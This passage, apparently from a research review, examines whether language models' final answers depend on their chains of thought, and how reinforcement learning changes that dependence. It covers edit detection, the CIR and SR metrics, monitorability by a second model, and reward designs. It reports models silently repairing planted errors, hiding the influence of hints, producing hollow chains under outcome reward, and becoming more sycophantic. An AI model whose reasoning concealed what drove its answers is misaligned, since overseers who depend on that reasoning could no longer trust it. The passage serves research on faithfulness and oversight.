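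Han, Lee and Do found that inconsistency caused more failures than missing causal influence did, so open correction doesn't account for most of the low scores. But even a silent correction doesn't show that a model's answers are independent of its reasoning. After ignoring the planted argument, the model may write a new chain of reasoning that it needs to reach its answer.

### Do models know that someone has edited their reasoning?

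If models could tell that their chains of thought had been edited, they might behave differently in these experiments than they normally do. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can detect such edits, using gpt-oss-120b, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.2 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B. They edited half of the chains and asked the models which ones had been changed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

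The models detected edits no better than chance when they weren't warned that edits were possible. With a warning, they usually did only slightly better, and the difference often wasn't statistically significant. On GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, most results were indistinguishable from chance even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the chain. Models were no better at detecting edits in their own chains than in other models' chains.

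In a further test, the researchers told models that a chain contained an edit and asked them to find it. On MMLU-Pro, the models found an inserted irrelevant step between 42.5% and 89.5% of the time, but a deleted or paraphrased step less than 10% of the time. They also did badly at finding an inserted step that was relevant to the problem but didn't follow from the reasoning.

This need not conflict with the jump in expressions of doubt after edits, because a model can object to a claim for being false or off topic without suspecting that someone else wrote it. The two studies agree that irrelevant text stands out. They also suggest that models, at least the open ones that outsiders can edit, rarely behave unusually because they have recognised a test.

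Von Recum and colleagues trained simple classifiers on their models' internal activations, and these distinguished paraphrased reasoning from original reasoning with up to 99.6% accuracy. The models that Napa and colleagues tested, however, could almost never find a paraphrased step. The two studies used different models, and rewording a whole opening leaves more evidence than rewording one step. Still, a difference in wording may affect a model's computation even when the model can't report it.

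### The missing comparison with prompted models

Very few experiments make the same edits to the reasoning of both prompted models and reasoning models. The seven-edit experiment tested nine models, all of them reasoning models, and the models given unhelpful thoughts were also reasoning models, so these studies can't show whether training for long reasoning changed how models respond to an edit.

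*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) provides the closest comparison. It measures whether models correct errors in their own output that they would correct if a user had supplied them. Non-reasoning models often failed to do so, while reasoning models had little or no such weakness. The table shows the average accuracy of two pairs of models.

| Non-reasoning model | Accuracy | With "Wait" added | Its reasoning counterpart |
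|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 56.7% | 90.2% | 90.8% (DeepSeek-R1-0528) |
| phi-4 | 32.5% | 70.1% | 70.7% (phi-4-reasoning-plus) |

A single word closed almost the whole gap, so the non-reasoning models could already correct most of these errors but usually didn't start to. Reasoning training seems mainly to have made them do so routinely. Qwen3 models still had the weakness in non-thinking mode, although both modes use the same parameters. These results are useful evidence about repair, but a higher rate of correction doesn't show that the answer depends more on the written reasoning.

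Tests of error-spotting don't show whether a model will follow a mistake in its own reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues report that QwQ-32B located the first mistake in 90% of supplied arithmetic chains, compared with 44% for GPT-4. But these models were given finished chains and told to look for a mistake. The experiment with unhelpful thoughts showed that a model can recognise a bad thought when asked and still follow it when it appears in its own thinking.

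Comparing results from separate studies would be just as misleading. In Xin's box-tracking test, capable prompted models almost always followed a false arrangement, whereas larger reasoning models nearly always recovered from a wrong step in mathematics. This large difference may not be due to training alone, because Xin's prompts included worked examples in a fixed format, which gave the models little reason to stop and check, and the false arrangements were all possible. Repeating the test on the same Qwen3 models with thinking switched on would show how much of the difference comes from the way they reason.

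## The same model before and after reinforcement learning

Many comparisons of prompted and reasoning models use models that differ in far more than reinforcement learning. Before-and-after studies mostly avoid this problem. Researchers measure how much a model's answers depend on its chain of thought, train the model with outcome-based reinforcement learning, then measure again. The architecture and pretraining stay the same, so the extra training is the most likely cause of any change.

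The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled. A trained model writes different chains, so the measurement after training usually applies to different text. The model may also have learned to answer more problems without a chain. Because training is expensive, most of these studies use models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

### Measuring dependence on 40 tasks

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest of these studies, *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated exercises such as geometry problems, small sudokus, ciphers and matrix operations. For each task, the model trained on 20,000 examples and could write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

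Their main score, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), comes from cutting the chain and forcing an answer. Let p(k) be the probability that the model gives its original final answer after reading the first k tokens of its chain, and p(T) the probability after all T tokens. The score averages the difference between these probabilities over the whole chain:

CIR = (1/T) × the sum of JS(p(k), p(T)) for k = 1 to T

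JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are. For two probabilities p and q of the same answer, it is

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, in bits. If a model gives its answer a probability of 0.1 early in the chain and 0.9 at the end, the midpoint is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an entropy of 0.469 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

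Suppose the probability of answering 9 to the bakery problem is 0.1 after the first sentence, 0.5 after the second and 0.9 after the third. If we count sentences instead of tokens, the divergences are 0.531, 0.147 and 0, so CIR, their average, is 0.226. A model that gave 9 a probability of 0.9 from the first sentence on would score 0.

CIR has two weaknesses. Like the area over the curve, it falls when a model adds checks after reaching its answer. In this example, three added sentences lower it to 0.113. CIR also depends on how certain the model is at the end. If the probability of the answer rises from 0.1 to 0.3, the divergence is only 0.047, so training that makes a model surer of its final answers can raise CIR even if the model uses its chain in the same way.

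The researchers' other score, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), tests whether the chain leads to an answer on its own. They delete the stated answer from the chain, then have GPT-4o-mini follow the chain once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. The test is lenient because a chain can omit steps and still pass, so an average SR near zero means the chains contain almost nothing specific.

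Training generally raised accuracy, but CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which suggests that the model had largely settled on its answer before it wrote the chain. Training for correct answers therefore doesn't reliably increase dependence on the chain. CIR didn't fall on the other 21 tasks, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning usually reduces dependence either.

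Some of the trained models' chains contain almost no reasoning. On the small sudokus, the model repeated the rules and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, but it wrote no deductions. When Yu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, another number puzzle, its chain shrank to "reasoning process here", a phrase the model had copied from the prompt's description of the format.

Other models gave broadly similar results. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 ended with low scores on most tasks. The 7-billion-parameter version ended with a higher SR on more tasks, although its CIR was still close to zero on some of them.

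The choice of tasks probably made low dependence more likely. The researchers picked tasks that Qwen2.5-3B could already sometimes solve, and trained on each task separately. A model trained on 20,000 versions of one puzzle has a good chance of learning a shortcut for it. Developers usually train reasoning models on a wide mixture of problems, where a single shortcut would help much less.

### When reward favours a useful chain

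Rewarding correct answers might make a model depend more on its written reasoning in some tasks but not in others. GRPO compares attempts at the same problem, so it can favour useful reasoning only if attempts that contain it succeed more often than attempts that don't.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem. In eight it works through the steps, and in the other eight it writes something vague and guesses. The formula for the advantage then gives these averages:

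| Situation | Worked attempts right | Vague attempts right | Average advantage, worked | Average advantage, vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the steps | 6 of 8 | 1 of 8 | +0.63 | −0.63 |
| It can answer without them | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| It makes mistakes in the steps | 1 of 8 | 2 of 8 | −0.16 | +0.16 |

Training favours the worked attempts only in the first row. In the second row, the chain can lose useful steps and become vague without lowering the reward. In the third row, vague chains earn more reward, even though correct steps would have helped.

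Rewarding correct answers should therefore increase a model's dependence on its chain if two conditions hold. The model must be unable to do as well without a useful chain, and it must already write useful chains often enough for training to reinforce them. The evidence suggests that the second condition matters as much as the first, though people often leave it out of the argument.

To test the first condition, Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B again on the same tasks, but with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning version had ended with both CIR and SR below 0.15, it was on average 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the version trained to answer immediately. On tasks where at least one of the scores ended high, the reasoning version was 18 points more accurate.

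Where the model could learn the task without reasoning, its answers stopped depending on the chain of thought. This is the best evidence for the argument because the researchers trained the direct-answer models separately and didn't use their accuracy to calculate CIR or SR, so the method doesn't force the two results to agree.

The results on harder mathematics also matched the argument's prediction. When the researchers trained the model on the most difficult level of the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Some of the rise in CIR may reflect greater certainty about the final answers, but the rise is large, and SR doesn't have that weakness.

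On the 40 ReasoningGym tasks, CIR and SR rose reliably only when accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. The improvement on MATH was 45 points, so 50 is probably not a general threshold. Across the ReasoningGym tasks, gains in accuracy correlated with gains in SR (0.57) but not significantly with gains in CIR (0.17). A large improvement may simply mean that the model had something to learn that it couldn't do without writing out its reasoning.

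### A few expert chains

The second condition explains a result that the first can't. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero, including small sudokus and matrix rotation. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model to imitate the reasoning, but not the final answers, in a few chains written by OpenAI's o3-mini. The table shows the approximate scores after reinforcement learning.

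| Expert chains | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without expert chains to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Useful reasoning would therefore have earned more reward on these tasks. The model didn't learn it through reinforcement learning because it rarely or never wrote such reasoning, and GRPO can reinforce only what appears in the model's own attempts.

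The expert chains may also have taught the model new methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning style. But two examples are too few to teach much about a task, and they still made a clear difference. Across the original 40 tasks, those with a higher CIR at the start tended to have a higher CIR at the end (correlation 0.40), as the second condition predicts.

DeepSeek first fine-tuned R1 on readable chains of reasoning. If the results for small models carry over, this fine-tuning could account for some of the dependence that researchers later attributed to reinforcement learning.

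### Difficulty without any new training

If models use their chains mainly when they need them, dependence should also vary with difficulty in a model without retraining. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* using Gemma-2-9B-IT, an instruction-tuned model. They took chains that had led to correct answers, changed one step in each, removed everything after it and let the model continue.

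The final answer became wrong in 3.9% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The model's normal accuracy on the three was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so the errors caused wrong answers more often on the tests where it was normally less accurate.

The researchers had changed numbers in the grade-school problems and verbal claims in the other two sets. When they changed verbal claims in the grade-school problems too, the rate was still only 6.5%. When they changed numbers in multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard, the rate was 64.5%. The type of change therefore can't explain the whole pattern. But the changes may not have caused some of the wrong answers on the harder tasks, since the model often gets such questions wrong anyway.

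Jia and Mu found that fewer errors carried through in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and they attribute this to reinforcement learning. But that model was trained by distillation, without reinforcement learning, so the result is better evidence about the effect of imitating reasoning chains that contain a lot of checking.

### Starting from a base model or a chat model

Fu and colleagues' GRPO runs show how much the starting model matters. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics word problems. They then applied their usual tests, randomising the chain of thought and adding a misleading hint to the prompt, on two arithmetic tasks, MATH-500, and three logic benchmarks.

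The table averages the relative effects over the six tasks. A pattern is ideal if randomising the chain significantly lowered accuracy and the hint didn't.

| Starting model | GRPO steps | Effect of randomising the chain | Effect of the hint | Ideal pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | 0 | 61.2% | 7.5% | 1 of 6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 200 | 53.0% | 7.7% | 2 of 6 |
| Instruction-tuned | 1,000 | 63.1% | 12.8% | 3 of 6 |
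| Instruction-tuned | 2,000 | 58.7% | 5.5% | 4 of 6 |
| Base | 0 | 41.2% | 56.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Base | 600 | 67.8% | 15.1% | 1 of 6 |
| Base | 1,000 | 62.8% | 11.1% | 0 of 6 |
| Base | 2,000 | 64.9% | 15.4% | 2 of 6 |

For the instruction-tuned model, the number of ideal patterns rose from one to four, which Fu and colleagues present as evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens the causal role of reasoning. But the average effect of the chain fell slightly, from 61.2% to 58.7%. This drop is smaller than the changes between checkpoints, so overall dependence probably didn't change.

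All the new ideal patterns came from changes in the hint's effect. Before training, randomising the chain already affected accuracy significantly on all six tasks. After training, the hint no longer had a significant effect on MATH-500 or on two of the logic benchmarks, ProofWriter and LogiQA. The change on LogiQA was very small, from 3.1% to 1.9%, but it moved the result into the ideal category.

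The average also combines opposite changes. The effect of randomising the chain rose from 69% to 94% on addition but fell from 90% to 73% on MATH-500, the test closest to the training data. The model may have learned to solve more MATH-500 problems without the chain, or to recover the answer from a damaged one. The effect of the hint on addition also rose, from 7% to 20%.

The base model depended more on its chain after reinforcement learning, with the average effect rising from 41.2% to 64.9%. About two thirds of this increase came from addition, where the effect rose from 5% to 98%. Without addition, the average rose from 48% to 58%. Before training, the model mostly ignored its chain on addition and followed the hint instead, losing 95% of its accuracy when the hint was wrong.

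The whole rise took place in the first 600 steps, after which the average fell slightly. This evidence suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't keep increasing dependence as training continues. The rise also brought the base model only to about the level where the instruction-tuned model started. Early reinforcement learning may therefore have taught the base model to base its answers on its written reasoning, which instruction tuning can also teach.

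The training did make the models harder to distract. Fu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to MATH-500 problems, such as "given that a = 7 and b = −5" in a question that uses neither letter. The instruction-tuned model lost 39% of its accuracy with these additions before GRPO, and about 17% after 2,000 steps. In a separate comparison using the same training data, distillation gave higher accuracy than GRPO on the original problems but lower accuracy on the versions with distractions.

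The researchers suggest that ignoring distractions and having an ideal causal pattern are related, and report a correlation of −0.68 between changes in the two measures. With so few checkpoints, the correlation isn't significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.065). The ideal pattern also requires the model to ignore a hint, so some correlation would be unsurprising even if dependence on the chain stayed the same.

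### Reinforcement learning after imitation

Developers often fine-tune a model on long chains of reasoning before they begin reinforcement learning. For the *RFEval* benchmark, Han and colleagues compared versions of two open model families, Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and Olmo-3-7B, from different stages of training. The benchmark's score requires both a coherent response and some influence from the planted argument. Only problems where that argument opposed the model's original position count, and coverage is the share of problems that meet this condition.

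| Training after the base model | MiMo-7B: score / coverage | Olmo-3-7B: score / coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.33% / 0.69 | 65.87% / 0.42 |
| Imitation only | 60.05% / 0.74 | 61.38% / 0.70 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.74% / 0.54 | – |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 46.32% / 0.72 | 50.93% / 0.73 |

Adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the score by 13.7 percentage points for MiMo and 10.5 for Olmo. Coverage, the share of problems that counted toward the score, was similar before and after. The comparisons with the base models are weaker evidence, especially for Olmo, where coverage for the base version was only 42%. The Olmo comparison may also include the effect of preference training, which was used to train the instruct model that Dalton tested.

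Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the training signal. Imitation rewards every token of a coherent response, whereas reinforcement learning mostly rewards the format and the final answer. A model that abandons a flawed argument without saying so and then answers correctly gets full reward, even though the benchmark counts its response as unfaithful.

That explanation is plausible, but it has more to do with coherence, the benchmark's most common point of failure, than with dependence. The drop of 10 to 14 points may therefore mean that reinforcement learning taught the models to correct errors without mentioning them. The drop doesn't show that the models could now answer without reasoning.

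Scores for different subjects also make a general loss of dependence on written reasoning less likely. On mathematics, the MiMo version trained with imitation and reinforcement learning scored 7.1%, while the version trained with reinforcement learning alone scored 33.5%. On legal questions, the first version scored higher, at 85.8% compared with 77.9%. A model should need its working most in mathematics, but a capable model can also detect and repair a planted mistake most easily there.

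MiMo's reinforcement-only version scored within a point of the base model, so reinforcement learning doesn't always lower the score. It may do so mainly when the model has already learned to write long chains of reasoning with a lot of checking, which give it more chances to abandon a planted argument.

### What changes during training

In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) tracked Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B over 800 steps of GRPO. Both models had already learned to write long chains of thought. The researchers trained separate versions on mathematics, code, science, instruction following and mixtures of these.

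Their main measure, monitorability, uses planted hints to test whether the chain discloses their influence. A second model, the monitor, reads the chain. The score is the share of influenced cases it catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. If the monitor catches 80% and clears 90%, the score is 0.72.

Monitorability mostly rose early and then levelled off. With mathematics data, it rose by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, then fell 0.04 below that peak. With all the data combined, it rose by 0.15 and then by another 0.09. The early figures are somewhat inflated because they use the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps, which would usually be above the starting point through random variation alone.

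The researchers attribute the gains to more predictable responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to stronger dependence on the reasoning. In checkpoints with higher monitorability, the answer tokens paid less attention to the reasoning. But attention shows only where a model reads from, and a small amount of attention to the right number can determine an answer.

They also repeated an earlier intervention that changes the conclusion of a finished chain. In Qwen3-4B, checkpoints with higher monitorability also tended to follow the edited chain more on most tasks. For the smaller model, the relationship varied by subject. This is better evidence about dependence than the attention results, and it doesn't fit well with the claim that dependence played no part. But the edited chains came mostly or entirely from other models, so the test shows how the checkpoints treat supplied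 reasoning, which may differ from how they treat their own.

The difficulty of the training problems also mattered. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy mathematics problems, 0.36 after training on a mixture and 0.21 after training on hard ones. The researchers suggest that the model solved the hard problems too rarely for training to establish consistent reasoning. This result concerns disclosure rather than dependence, but it resembles the third row of the GRPO example, where problems that are too hard give training little useful reasoning to reinforce.

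### Why the studies disagree

Differences in the starting model explain much of the disagreement. A base model may barely use its chain, so reinforcement learning can greatly increase its dependence. An instruction-tuned model often depends on its chain already, so its dependence can't increase as much. A model that has imitated long chains also tends to check its reasoning, which can make it reject altered text more often after reinforcement learning.

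The task also matters, for the reasons in the GRPO example. The same model came to depend more on its chain when it trained on hard mathematics, and less on many small puzzles that it could learn to answer directly. Reinforcement learning also strengthens direct answering, because it makes the tokens of a correct answer more likely, as well as the chain before them. A model can therefore come to depend less on its chain for a task even if its written reasoning improves.

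Different measures can also give opposite results for the same model. Suppose a model can't solve the bakery problem after training until it has worked out 84 and 36. Cutting its chain will show strong dependence. If a researcher then plants "Seven trays of 12 make 88 rolls", the model may write 84 in the next line without comment and answer 9. Under *RFEval*, that would count as a failure, while a test based on changed answers would show no effect. All three results would be accurate, because a model can need its own reasoning and still reject a planted mistake.

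The effect of scale is the least certain part of the comparison. The largest pair with an intervention test is R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Skywork-OR1-32B-Preview. Training in that pair started from a distilled model, so it can't show what reinforcement learning would do to a large base model.

The GRPO checkpoints from He and colleagues are smaller and were not compared with their starting models. Results from small models could overstate or understate how much larger models depend on written reasoning. A larger model needs written reasoning for fewer problems, but it also writes correct steps more often, which gives reinforcement learning more useful reasoning to reward. R1-Zero and its base model would be a natural pair for a test at larger scale.

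### Rewarding dependence itself

If rewarding correct answers doesn't reliably increase dependence, developers could reward dependence directly. Yu and colleagues tried this by adding CIR to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = correctness + β × CIR

The best value of the weight β was 1. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, this setting raised both CIR and SR and left final accuracy about the same, without any expert chains. Adding SR to the reward instead had similar benefits. Neither addition reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first.

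A higher CIR doesn't guarantee sensible reasoning, though. In one example, the model had to count the swaps needed to turn a string of ones and zeros into an alternating pattern. After training with the CIR reward, it wrote almost 40 apparently arbitrary numbers and concluded that the answer was 557. Nobody could predict that answer from the question, so it depends heavily on the chain. The formula gives such an attempt credit for CIR even if the answer is wrong.

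In *CRoS*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of reward on a different model, Gemma-3-4B. They trained it on two types of puzzle and measured its accuracy on five others. Unlike the researchers in the earlier study, they gave the extra reward only for correct answers.

| Extra reward | Average chain length | Accuracy on unseen puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,890 tokens | 41.8% |
| The answer changes when the chain is cut | 350 tokens | 34.2% |
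| CIR | 316 tokens | 34.2% |
| The answer changes when a mistake is added | 754 tokens | 43.0% |
| The answer becomes less likely when lines are shuffled | 1,762 tokens | 46.8% |

The two rewards based on cutting the chain produced short, uninformative chains and reduced accuracy below the untrained model's 37.0%. A vague chain can score well under such a reward because the model is nearly guessing, so almost any cut changes its answer. With the reward for following planted mistakes, 12% of chains contained words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% under ordinary reinforcement learning. This drop would be expected if training penalises a model for repairing errors.

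These harms aren't inevitable. When the researchers trained the model on only one of the two puzzles, its accuracy on unseen puzzles was 43.4% with the CIR reward and 39.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. The outcome seems to depend on the training data, which may be why the two studies reached different conclusions about whether rewarding CIR is safe.

Yu, Chen and colleagues' own method, also named CRoS, shuffles the lines of the chain and leaves each line intact. If F is the score, s the original chain and s′ a shuffled version, then

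F = log P(answer | s) − the average of log P(answer | s′)

with the log-probabilities averaged over the answer's tokens. Because shuffling keeps every line, the model can't raise this score just by leaving information out. In a larger test with 500 questions per puzzle type, though, its advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning shrank from 5.0 percentage points to 1.3.

The method also measures only sensitivity to the order of the reasoning, which is narrower than dependence on it. It calculates the probabilities with a frozen copy of the starting model, so it rewards chains whose order matters to the untrained model, whether or not the trained model depends on them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, shuffling the lines barely affected much larger reasoning models that failed completely without a chain, so a model can need its reasoning and still score close to zero.

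Basu and Chakraborty propose dropping a random step during training and rewarding the model if its answer changes. This would discourage redundant checks, even useful ones. *FaithRL* (Gui, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards steps that a verifier finds to be supported by the evidence. This avoids rewarding fragile reasoning, but a well-supported step may still have no effect on the answer.

Greater dependence can also make a model easier to mislead. In the *CRoS* experiments, a sycophancy score based on four kinds of planted hint rose from 0.106 in the starting model to 0.139 after ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.218 with the shuffling reward. The model trained with the shuffling reward also declined unanswerable questions less often, but it acknowledged the hint in 34.0% of the cases where it followed one, compared with 18.8% after ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers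 suggest that a model that relies more on its written reasoning is more likely to carry a bad idea from that reasoning into its answer.
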